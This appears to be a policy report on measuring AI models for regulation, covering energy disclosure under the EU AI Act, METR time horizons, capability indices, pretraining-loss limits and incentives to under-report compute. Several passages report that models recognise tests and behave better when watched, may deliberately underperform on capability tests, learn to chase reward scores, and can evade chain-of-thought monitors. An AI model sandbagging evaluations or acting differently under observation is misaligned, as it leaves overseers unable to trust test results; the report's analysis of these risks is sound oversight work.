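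A market-based figure of zero can reflect a real cut in emissions. If a company signs a fifteen-year contract that allows a developer to build a new wind farm, emissions fall, though the company gets almost no credit under location-based accounting. But buying a certificate from a hydroelectric dam that has been running since the 1960s changes very little, and buying solar power at noon doesn't stop a gas plant from supplying the data centre at midnight. Someone who sees only the reported zero can't tell which of these the company did.

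Location-based figures seem the better default for judging a model's physical effects, with purchases listed separately. The Green Software Foundation's standard for software emissions similarly uses local grid intensity and gives no credit for offsets. Under the AI Act, companies report energy rather than carbon, so they can't reduce the reported figure by buying certificates.

Meta's 8,930 tonnes is also an estimate. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, 17% more than the calculation above, and multiplied them by 700 watts, the H100's rated maximum. Using one kilowatt per chip to include the rest of the server would raise the total by over 40%.

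### What training energy leaves out

The form's biggest omission is the energy a model uses after release. Google estimates that a typical prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. At that rate, a service answering a billion prompts a day would use as much electricity as the Llama training run (32 GWh) in a little over four months. Training may therefore account for only a small part of a popular model's lifetime energy use, though it accounts for nearly all of it when hardly anyone uses the model.

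The form's benchmark for inference (running a finished model) doesn't fill this gap. Fischer found that classifying sixteen images at a time took less energy per image than classifying four, although the model performed the same operations on each one. An operator can group requests like this only if it has many simultaneous users.

Fine-tuning a model also uses energy. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) cites measurements for BLOOMZ-7B, an open language model, whose original training took 51,686 kWh and whose fine-tuning took another 7,571 kWh, about 15% as much. If ten companies each fine-tune a model like this, together they will use more electricity than the original developer did.

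Another gap is that Annex XI doesn't mention failed runs and experiments. The Commission leaves them out of compute totals because they add nothing to the model's capabilities, but that reason doesn't apply to energy, since a failed run emits as much carbon per kWh as a successful one. When the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, measured its own work on a series of language models, it found that development before the final runs added about 50% to the environmental impact of the final training.

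Making chips, building data centers and discarding servers also harm the environment, but an electricity figure leaves them out. Their share of the total impact grows as the grid gets cleaner. In a country with almost carbon-free electricity, making the hardware may cause most of a model's emissions. A developer there could replace working chips with slightly more efficient ones and report lower energy use, even though the model's total emissions had risen.

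### What companies disclosed in 2025

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives the most detailed published account of energy per prompt. It attributes 0.24 Wh to the median text prompt in May 2025: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the servers' processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines on standby, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. A narrower method that others had used gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. Google could have published that figure instead without an arithmetical error, and its assistant would have looked more than twice as efficient.

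Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but gave no method. A life-cycle study published the following month by the French company Mistral estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, including those from making the servers.

| Company | What the figure describes | Electricity | Carbon | Water | What it counted |
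|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 ml | Servers, idle machines, overhead and hardware manufacture; market-based carbon; no training |
| OpenAI | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.32 ml | Not explained |
| Mistral | One 400-token response | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 ml | Life-cycle effects, including making servers; not users' devices |

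Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is over 170 times as high. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in efficiency, but it's impossible to say how much because the models, response lengths and accounting methods all differ. On the German grid, Google's 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.09 g of emissions, three times the figure Google reported, not counting emissions from hardware.

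Because Google reported a median, outsiders also can't use the figure to calculate the total energy its prompts use. They would need the average and the number of prompts, and Google gave neither. A few prompts ask a model to reason for several minutes or write a long report, and these can use many times more energy than a typical one. They raise the average but barely affect the median, so the calculation above for a billion prompts a day is probably too low.

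Mistral's study comes closest to measuring environmental impact, since it covers manufacture, water and materials. Google's breakdown is better for checking electricity use. A regulator would want both kinds of information from every company, produced by one method, but so far each company has chosen its own.

### The rules that the Commission postponed

Article 53(5) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, empowers the Commission to address this problem by setting methods of measurement and calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Until it does, each provider can describe its own method on the Code's form.

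*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), relying on an account of an internal note, reports that in February 2026 the Commission listed energy reporting among the secondary rules it had "de-prioritised" for the year. The note did not make clear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting those rules in 2026. The Commission's top priority was the procedure for enforcing the rules on AI models. That order is defensible for a small office, but companies were filling in their forms in the meantime.

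In April the Commission went ahead with preparatory work, asking AI developers for information to support a study of energy measurement and a possible energy label. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) gave the deadline as 15 May. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers use as well as training, so it could lead to a wider definition than the Code's.

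Anjinho closed her inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act, so the "N/A" box may remain for some time.

Rules for data centres provide some of the missing information, but by building rather than by model. The European Commission (2026) notes in a draft regulation for rating data centres that EU law requires member states to make them publish information on their energy performance. Not all of this information reaches the public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental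 information, arguing that EU rules keep individual data centres' energy and water use secret.

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) found the same emphasis on buildings across eleven jurisdictions. It proposes that developers disclose how much energy each model consumes in use and where the computing happens. Reporting the location would add very little paperwork, and it would improve a carbon estimate more than reporting the megawatt-hours to another significant figure.

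### Whether to require metering

Euronews (2024) reported that Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, said that during the negotiations over the Act it had been "hardly possible to measure" AI's effect on energy use. A data centre's total use appears on its electricity bill, so this claim is hard to accept for a whole data centre. It is more plausible for a single model, because a data centre may run hundreds of jobs for different customers and somebody has to divide the total between them.

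There is a good case for accepting estimates for now. Many developers rent their chips and have no access to the meters, and nobody can meter a run that finished in 2024. An error of 40% is also small compared with the hundredfold difference in training compute, and with it energy, between a model at the EU's lower threshold and one at the higher. No legal duty begins at a particular number of megawatt-hours, so a wrong energy figure doesn't move any company into or out of regulation.

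An estimate calculated from compute gives the regulator almost no new information, because the AI Office can already ask for the number of operations. If a provider multiplies that number by a standard amount of energy per operation, two developers with equal compute will report equal energy, and the more efficient one will get no credit, even if the other uses twice as much electricity because it has old chips in a badly cooled building.

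Metering would reveal that difference, and it is easiest to start with training. A large training run occupies whole servers for weeks, so there is little need to divide the electricity between customers. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* argues for measuring at the level of the server, which captures the components that chip-based estimates miss. The operator can then multiply by its PUE to include the rest of the building's electricity use. Inference is harder to meter because one server may handle requests for several models in the same minute, so operators would probably have to rely on an agreed method of dividing the total.

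The difficulty of getting energy readings for rented chips is more contractual than technical. If the Commission withdrew the "N/A" option for new models, developers would have to ask cloud companies for the readings, and cloud companies that wanted their business would supply them.

A reasonable rule would require metering for new training runs above 10^25 operations and accept documented estimates for everything else. Under the same assumptions as the Llama calculation, a run of 10^25 operations uses about 8 GWh, or around $800,000 of electricity at ten cents per kWh. The utility already meters this electricity for billing.

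## Test scores and pretraining loss as closer measures of capability

Nobody can meter a model's capabilities the way a utility meters its electricity use. The closest thing to a direct measurement is an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The experimenters measure how much access raises the success rate.

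Suppose 5% of the novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would require about 75 people in each group. Even then, the experiment would measure only a proxy, since the volunteers work with harmless substitutes and lack a terrorist's motives. Test scores and pretraining loss are also proxies, but they are closer measures of capability than compute is, because they measure the results of training rather than the resources it used.

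### How tests wear out

Most capability tests are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, offers four options per question, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model could legitimately reach is near 93%. By 2025 the test could hardly distinguish between good models, and companies stopped reporting their scores on it.

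This is a serious problem for safety decisions, because companies often justify releasing a model by pointing to what it failed to do. If it can't complete the hard tasks on a test, it presumably can't do something harder. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests that can support this reasoning are becoming scarce. A score of 98% shows that a model can do at least what the test covers, but not how much more it can do.

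### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, which has no upper limit. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the time the professionals took. The task length at which the model has a 50% success rate is its *time horizon*.

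In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both intervals include eight hours, so if a law had applied to models with a horizon above that length, these results could not have settled whether it covered either model.

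Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide intervals to a shortage of long tasks, for many of which the human completion time is a guess. METR expanded its task collection in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the expanded collection as nearly saturated.

A horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The 50% success rate is also a convention. An attacker who can try to break into a network a hundred times may need only 5%, while a hospital might want over 99%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. If each task took a working month, paying professionals $100 an hour to do all 300 once would cost $5 million.

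METR published its latest update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

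These open-ended tasks may well be a better guide to real work. METR warned in its January note that automatically marked tests tend to overstate real-world performance, because developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. But if experts have to judge the answers, testing takes longer and two panels may disagree, which is awkward if legal duties depend on the result.

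### One score from many tests

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built on the stitching method of Ho and colleagues, gets around the ceiling of any single test by combining many. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of reference notes, explains, it uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. Each model has an ability (A) and each test a difficulty (D) on the same scale. The model's expected score on a test is then roughly

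score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where e is about 2.718 and s describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 50 points above scores 99.3%. Another 10 points of ability would lift that last score only to 99.8%, so the index has to rely on harder tests to measure it.

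The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Anthropic maintains its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. According to the companion notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because the internal and public data overlap so little. Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's scores because they don't have the tests.

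An index measures general progress well but is a weaker measure of any particular danger. A model with a middling score could still be excellent at virology, and SB 53 focuses more on weapons and cyberattacks than on average performance across hundreds of abilities.

### Effort and test awareness

The same model can get very different scores depending on how much effort the tester makes. Testers can improve the prompts, supply tools and write scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work in steps and check its results. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high levels of this effort. The higher score matters more to a regulator because determined users will also make an effort. But a public body with generic tools may not be able to reproduce the scores a developer gets from its own model.

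Models can also recognise tests. METR's progress report says they typically do, and that they behave better when they do. This mostly makes tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it will deceive its user, less reliable. In tests of what it *can* do, a model might deliberately underperform. METR uses automated monitors to catch this, but if they miss it, the results will understate what a dangerous model can do.

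The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that governance based on capabilities needs accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. This has led some people to look for a measure that doesn't involve tasks.

### What pretraining loss measures

To measure pretraining loss, a developer gives the pretrained model a text that it has not seen before and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

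loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose the text is three tokens long and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is e raised to the loss, or about 2.2 here, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, it is also called log-perplexity.

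*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reported OpenAI's pretraining losses and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

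Models may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's unreleased November model has reached 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

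Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff quickly added that this wasn't yet a specific proposal.

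Loss has advantages over tests. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, it hasn't saturated, and it may reveal new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It is also a better measure than compute, because better algorithms and data lower the loss even when compute stays the same. Jared Kaplan, whose disclosure about Anthropic's compute damaged the case for compute thresholds, considers loss a much better guide to ability than total compute, but he opposes basing a limit on loss alone.

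### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't include anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His reply to Pachocki published Anthropic's own losses and compared them with its internal version of the ECI. These are some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
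| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses are almost identical although their scores differ by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. A limit on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in public ones, so the index is less reliable for comparing models between the two companies than within one.

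Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The two models still differed enough that few users would have mistaken one for the other.

Kaplan's figures for 2026 support the use of loss more strongly. Among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 to the unreleased November model for which 机器之心 gives both numbers, the ranking by loss is almost the same as the ranking by the index. The only exception is Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher than an internal model from August that had a lower loss. Over the series, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Reinforcement learning was presumably improving over the same months, which would explain some of this agreement. Still, loss looks like a decent guide to the order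 of one company's recent models.

Pretraining loss is a much worse guide to the size of the steps between models. 机器之心 reports that METR found the ECI had not sped up as much as OpenAI's loss. A given fall in loss can therefore correspond to different gains in ability. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted where on the chart any of them would appear. A limit at a loss of 0.70 could therefore be too late for one danger and needlessly early for another.

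### Why companies can't compare their losses

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is therefore little evidence that it is a better model than GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876.

Part of the difference comes from how each company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,170 for both. A company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,800 would report 0.65.

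Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens easily fixes this part. Choosing the text is harder. A model usually predicts its own company's code better than outside code, because it may have trained on similar files. Loss on code is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of pathogens. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks an outside party could easily make a shared data set. That party would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

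Even OpenAI's own series may be inconsistent. Mowshowitz is concerned that it doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

### How developers can move the number

Some ordinary engineering choices raise the measured loss without making the final product worse. Developers normally make smaller training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, and the schedule they choose affects the loss. Training for an objective other than predicting the next token also affects it. Formatting the test text differently from the training data raises the loss too, because the model assigns probability to the wrong punctuation or layout.

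In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how loss can understate capability. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick at once.

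A subtler version could be enough to get under a limit. A developer could make its model assign about 150 times less probability to one token in every hundred. The negative log probability of each of those tokens would rise by about 5, which would raise the average loss by 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then appear to have a loss of 0.73. At the rate before 2026, OpenAI needed more than two years to lower its loss by that much.

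Kaplan argues that this kind of distortion would do a company almost no harm, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a capability index, the company would have to weaken its product or lie about the result. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both could be right, since sabotage is easy but leaves traces in the training code and data, which an auditor could read. Larsen and colleagues would also let auditors train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

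### A push towards reinforcement learning

Under a limit on pretraining loss, a company could still take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it with far more reinforcement learning. It could also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks relying more on reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous, because it rewards results and can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and intense training can amplify a mistake in the reward for any one of them.

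As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later training. Anthropic's automated audit gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining did better. But Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2, which got the best score, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Models behave better when they know they are being tested, so part of the trend may reflect better detection of tests rather than better behaviour. The trend is also weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from four models made by one company.

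However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan replies that companies can use the same stronger pretrained models to build stronger monitors. He thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the bigger risk. If he's right about that, it makes sense to limit both.

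Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, though they agree it is incomplete. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on loss couldn't hold progress back indefinitely. It would still delay progress, and companies could add other limits later.

They worry more about what they call *overhang*. Under a limit on loss, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models. If a company then abandoned the limit, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. That would be more effective but much harder to check, because a regulator would have to judge the purpose of thousands of small experiments.

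### Compute, loss and tests compared

Measuring the loss of a model with 100 billion active parameters on ten million tokens of text takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. One H100 can do that in less than an hour and a half, for under $3 at the rental price used earlier. METR's tests cost far more, because somebody has to invent the tasks and pay people to do them.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
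|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Weakens as algorithms improve | Reflects better algorithms and data, but misses reinforcement learning | Closest to the target for the abilities they cover, until scores saturate |
| Timing | Estimate available before training | Forecast before training; measurement during and after pretraining | After later training, and again after major updates |
| Cost | Very low, from existing records | A few dollars of computing, once a suitable text exists | Potentially millions of dollars for long tasks with human comparisons |
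| Verifiability | Needs the developer's records | Needs access to the pretrained model, which companies rarely release | Outsiders can repeat tests on released models, but need permission for internal ones |

Outside evaluators who are given access to a company's evidence may not be able to publish it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. A regulator that wants to use tests of internal models would need the right to see such material itself.

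Under Pachocki's limits on loss, a developer that reached one would have to stop. The exchange over o3 and GPT-4.5 is a strong argument against relying on loss alone for that decision. It is a weaker argument against using loss to trigger further testing, because a false alarm would then lead only to some unnecessary tests.

A regulator could ask every developer that trains a model with more than 10^24 operations to run the pretrained model on a secret text in the presence of an auditor. If the loss were unusually low, the developer would have to run the full tests early, before putting the model through reinforcement learning or using it inside the company. Models like o3 would still get past this check, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after each large round of reinforcement learning, whatever the pretraining loss.

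## What a developer gains by reporting a convenient number

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model took 9.9 × 10^24 operations to train doesn't have to notify the Commission. At 1.01 × 10^25, it must notify and meet the systemic-risk duties. The two figures differ by 2%, much less than the error in most estimates, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower one.

### Four ways to stay under a threshold

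Suppose a used car sells for much more with under 60,000 miles on it, and the odometer is broken. One seller invents a figure. A second works out the mileage from fuel receipts and assumes the highest fuel consumption he can defend. A third leaves out the miles he drove on a private track, because the form asks about road use. A fourth starts taking the train once the car reaches 59,900 miles, so his is the only car less worn than it would otherwise have been.

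AI developers have the same options:

| Behaviour | What it does to the figure | Is it lawful under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a false figure | Makes it inaccurate | No |
| Choosing favourable assumptions within the permitted margin | May make it inaccurate, by a limited amount | Yes, if the estimate is the developer's best judgement |
| Choosing a favourable reading of what counts | Keeps it accurate, but only under that reading | Only if the reading is correct |
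| Really changing the training to stay below the threshold | Keeps it accurate, but may make compute a less valid proxy | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer can be fined for infringing the Act's rules for these models or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The breach can be intentional or negligent, so a developer that miscounts through carelessness can also be fined.

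A developer can't rely on the 30% margin if its own logs show that its assumption is wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models that a developer made by continuing the training of existing ones, illustrates how much can depend on a single assumption. Using utilisation figures measured for each stage of training, the developer put its larger model's compute at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 2.2 times what it would have got by assuming 30% utilisation throughout. The same assumption would have lowered the smaller model's figure from 1.6 × 10^23 to about 8.5 × 10^22.

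The choice had no legal effect, because both models were far below 10^25, and the higher figure may itself be too high. It includes a stage with 85% utilisation, above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. But the developer called its 30% assumption "conservative". That is a cautious estimate of how hard the chips worked, but it lowers the compute estimate, which is not cautious when legal obligations depend on a compute threshold. The two figures also differ by a factor of 2.2, well outside the margin. A developer with these measurements could not defend the lower figure, but one that had never measured utilisation might be able to. This gives developers a reason not to measure, unless the Commission treats a failure to measure as negligence.

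Disputes about what counts are harder to judge. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer may disagree with the guidelines openly and in good faith. The Commission would presumably have to show that the developer should have known its interpretation was wrong before imposing a fine.

Training a smaller model to avoid legal duties is lawful, and it may be what legislators wanted if the smaller model is less dangerous. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), however, argues that it is rational for firms facing risk-based rules to reduce their formal exposure rather than their real impact, for instance by moving work to another organisation.

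A regulator can't tell from a compute total whether the developer kept it low to stay under a threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, but any company would like to spend less on chips, whether or not there is a threshold.

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually analyse false reporting with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Honest reporting pays if

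p × F > S

A developer that reports a false figure saves S in compliance costs, but there is a chance p that the regulator detects the false figure and fines the developer F. On average, lying saves the developer money only if p is less than S/F.

Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose the systemic-risk duties would cost a developer €6 million for risk assessments, model evaluations and better security. A firm with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million, and at that maximum a 2% chance of detection is enough for the expected fine to equal the €6 million saved by avoiding the duties. For a firm with €200 million in turnover, 3% would be only €6 million, so the €15 million cap applies and the chance of detection would have to be 40%.

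| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Detection chance needed at the maximum fine | Detection chance needed at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | 40% | No chance is high enough |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 20% | No chance is high enough |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 2% | 20% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 0.4% | 4% |

The third column shows an upper bound on deterrence, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If fines are a tenth of the maximum, even certain detection won't deter the two smaller firms in the table, because they would pay less than they had saved.

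The saving may also be larger than the compliance cost. If the duties delayed a launch and cost the €10 billion firm another €100 million in sales, S would be €106 million and the necessary chance of detection would rise from 2% to 35%. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch, so such a delay would come from the developer's own testing and security work.

Lying is also less attractive because, if a developer fails to notify and the Commission finds out, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer that then has to pay the full €6 million on top of the fine has saved nothing. The condition becomes p × (F + S) > S, which reduces the smaller firm's figure from 40% to 29%. This probably overstates the effect, since a developer can't carry out last year's risk assessment retroactively.

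The Commission also has several years to discover a breach. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day a continuing breach ends. Any investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten. If the chance of discovery is 5% each year, the chance of being discovered at some point is 23% over five years and 40% over ten. But a start-up that may be bankrupt in two years has little reason to worry about a fine in year eight.

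A fast-growing company could face a larger fine, because the cap depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year". If this means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, a developer whose turnover grew from €200 million when it misreported to €10 billion in the year before the decision would face a maximum of €300 million instead of €15 million.

American fines are much smaller. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so if avoiding the duties saved a large developer $6 million, the fine for a single violation would not be enough to deter it. The state would have to prove more than six violations, or the developer would have to care about something besides the fine, such as its reputation with customers.

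### Why audits cannot deter a lawful choice

An audit raises the probability of detection, p, but if the developer has done nothing unlawful, the fine, F, is zero, so the expected fine, p × F, is also zero.

Suppose a developer has two defensible estimates, 9 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25, and relies on the lower one. An auditor then checks every log and establishes that the higher one was right. The developer must now notify the Commission and comply. But the true value is within 30% of the developer's estimate, so the estimate was permissible unless the auditor can show that the developer knew better. The developer takes on the same duties it would have had with the higher estimate, but later, so even the certainty of an audit would not deter it from choosing the lower one.

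More frequent audits would shorten the time a developer could benefit, but removing the choice would work better. If the Commission had adopted the geometric mean that Erben and colleagues recommended, the developer would have had to report 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission could also require notification whenever the upper end of the margin reaches the threshold, at estimates above about 7.7 × 10^24. Some developers would notify unnecessarily, but a developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could no longer avoid notifying by choosing favourable assumptions. It would have to lie, which audits and fines can deter.

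### Why figures cluster below a sharp threshold

At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, going from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25 operations costs about $280,000 in extra chip time. It also triggers duties that, on the assumption above, cost €6 million. Using 2% more compute would hardly ever improve a model enough to justify that expense, so developers that would have ended up slightly above the threshold have a reason to stop just below it.

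The further a developer's planned training run exceeds the 10^25 threshold, the less incentive it has to stay below it. By the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations can cut its run to just under 10^25 and accept about 3% more removable error. One that planned to use 10^26 would have to accept about 41% more, and would probably rather pay for compliance. Economists call the resulting pattern *bunching*, with more cases than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

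In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council (a committee of elected staff representatives with its own budget) and a profit-sharing scheme. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) treats this pattern as the result of companies actually staying small to avoid the law, and estimates that the regulations cost the same as a 2.3% variable tax on labour.

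Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted the employees again using social security records, which are hard to falsify because employers must file them for each worker. The spike at 49 disappeared in the new count. Many of the companies had grown past 50 employees but kept declaring 49.

Honest mistakes can't easily explain this. Mistakes were common, since only 10% to 20% of companies declared the number of employees that the researchers calculated. But the share that declared too few rose sharply at the threshold, from about 50% to 70%. Companies also under-reported by the amount they needed to declare 49 employees. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among companies with 50, and by two among companies with 51.

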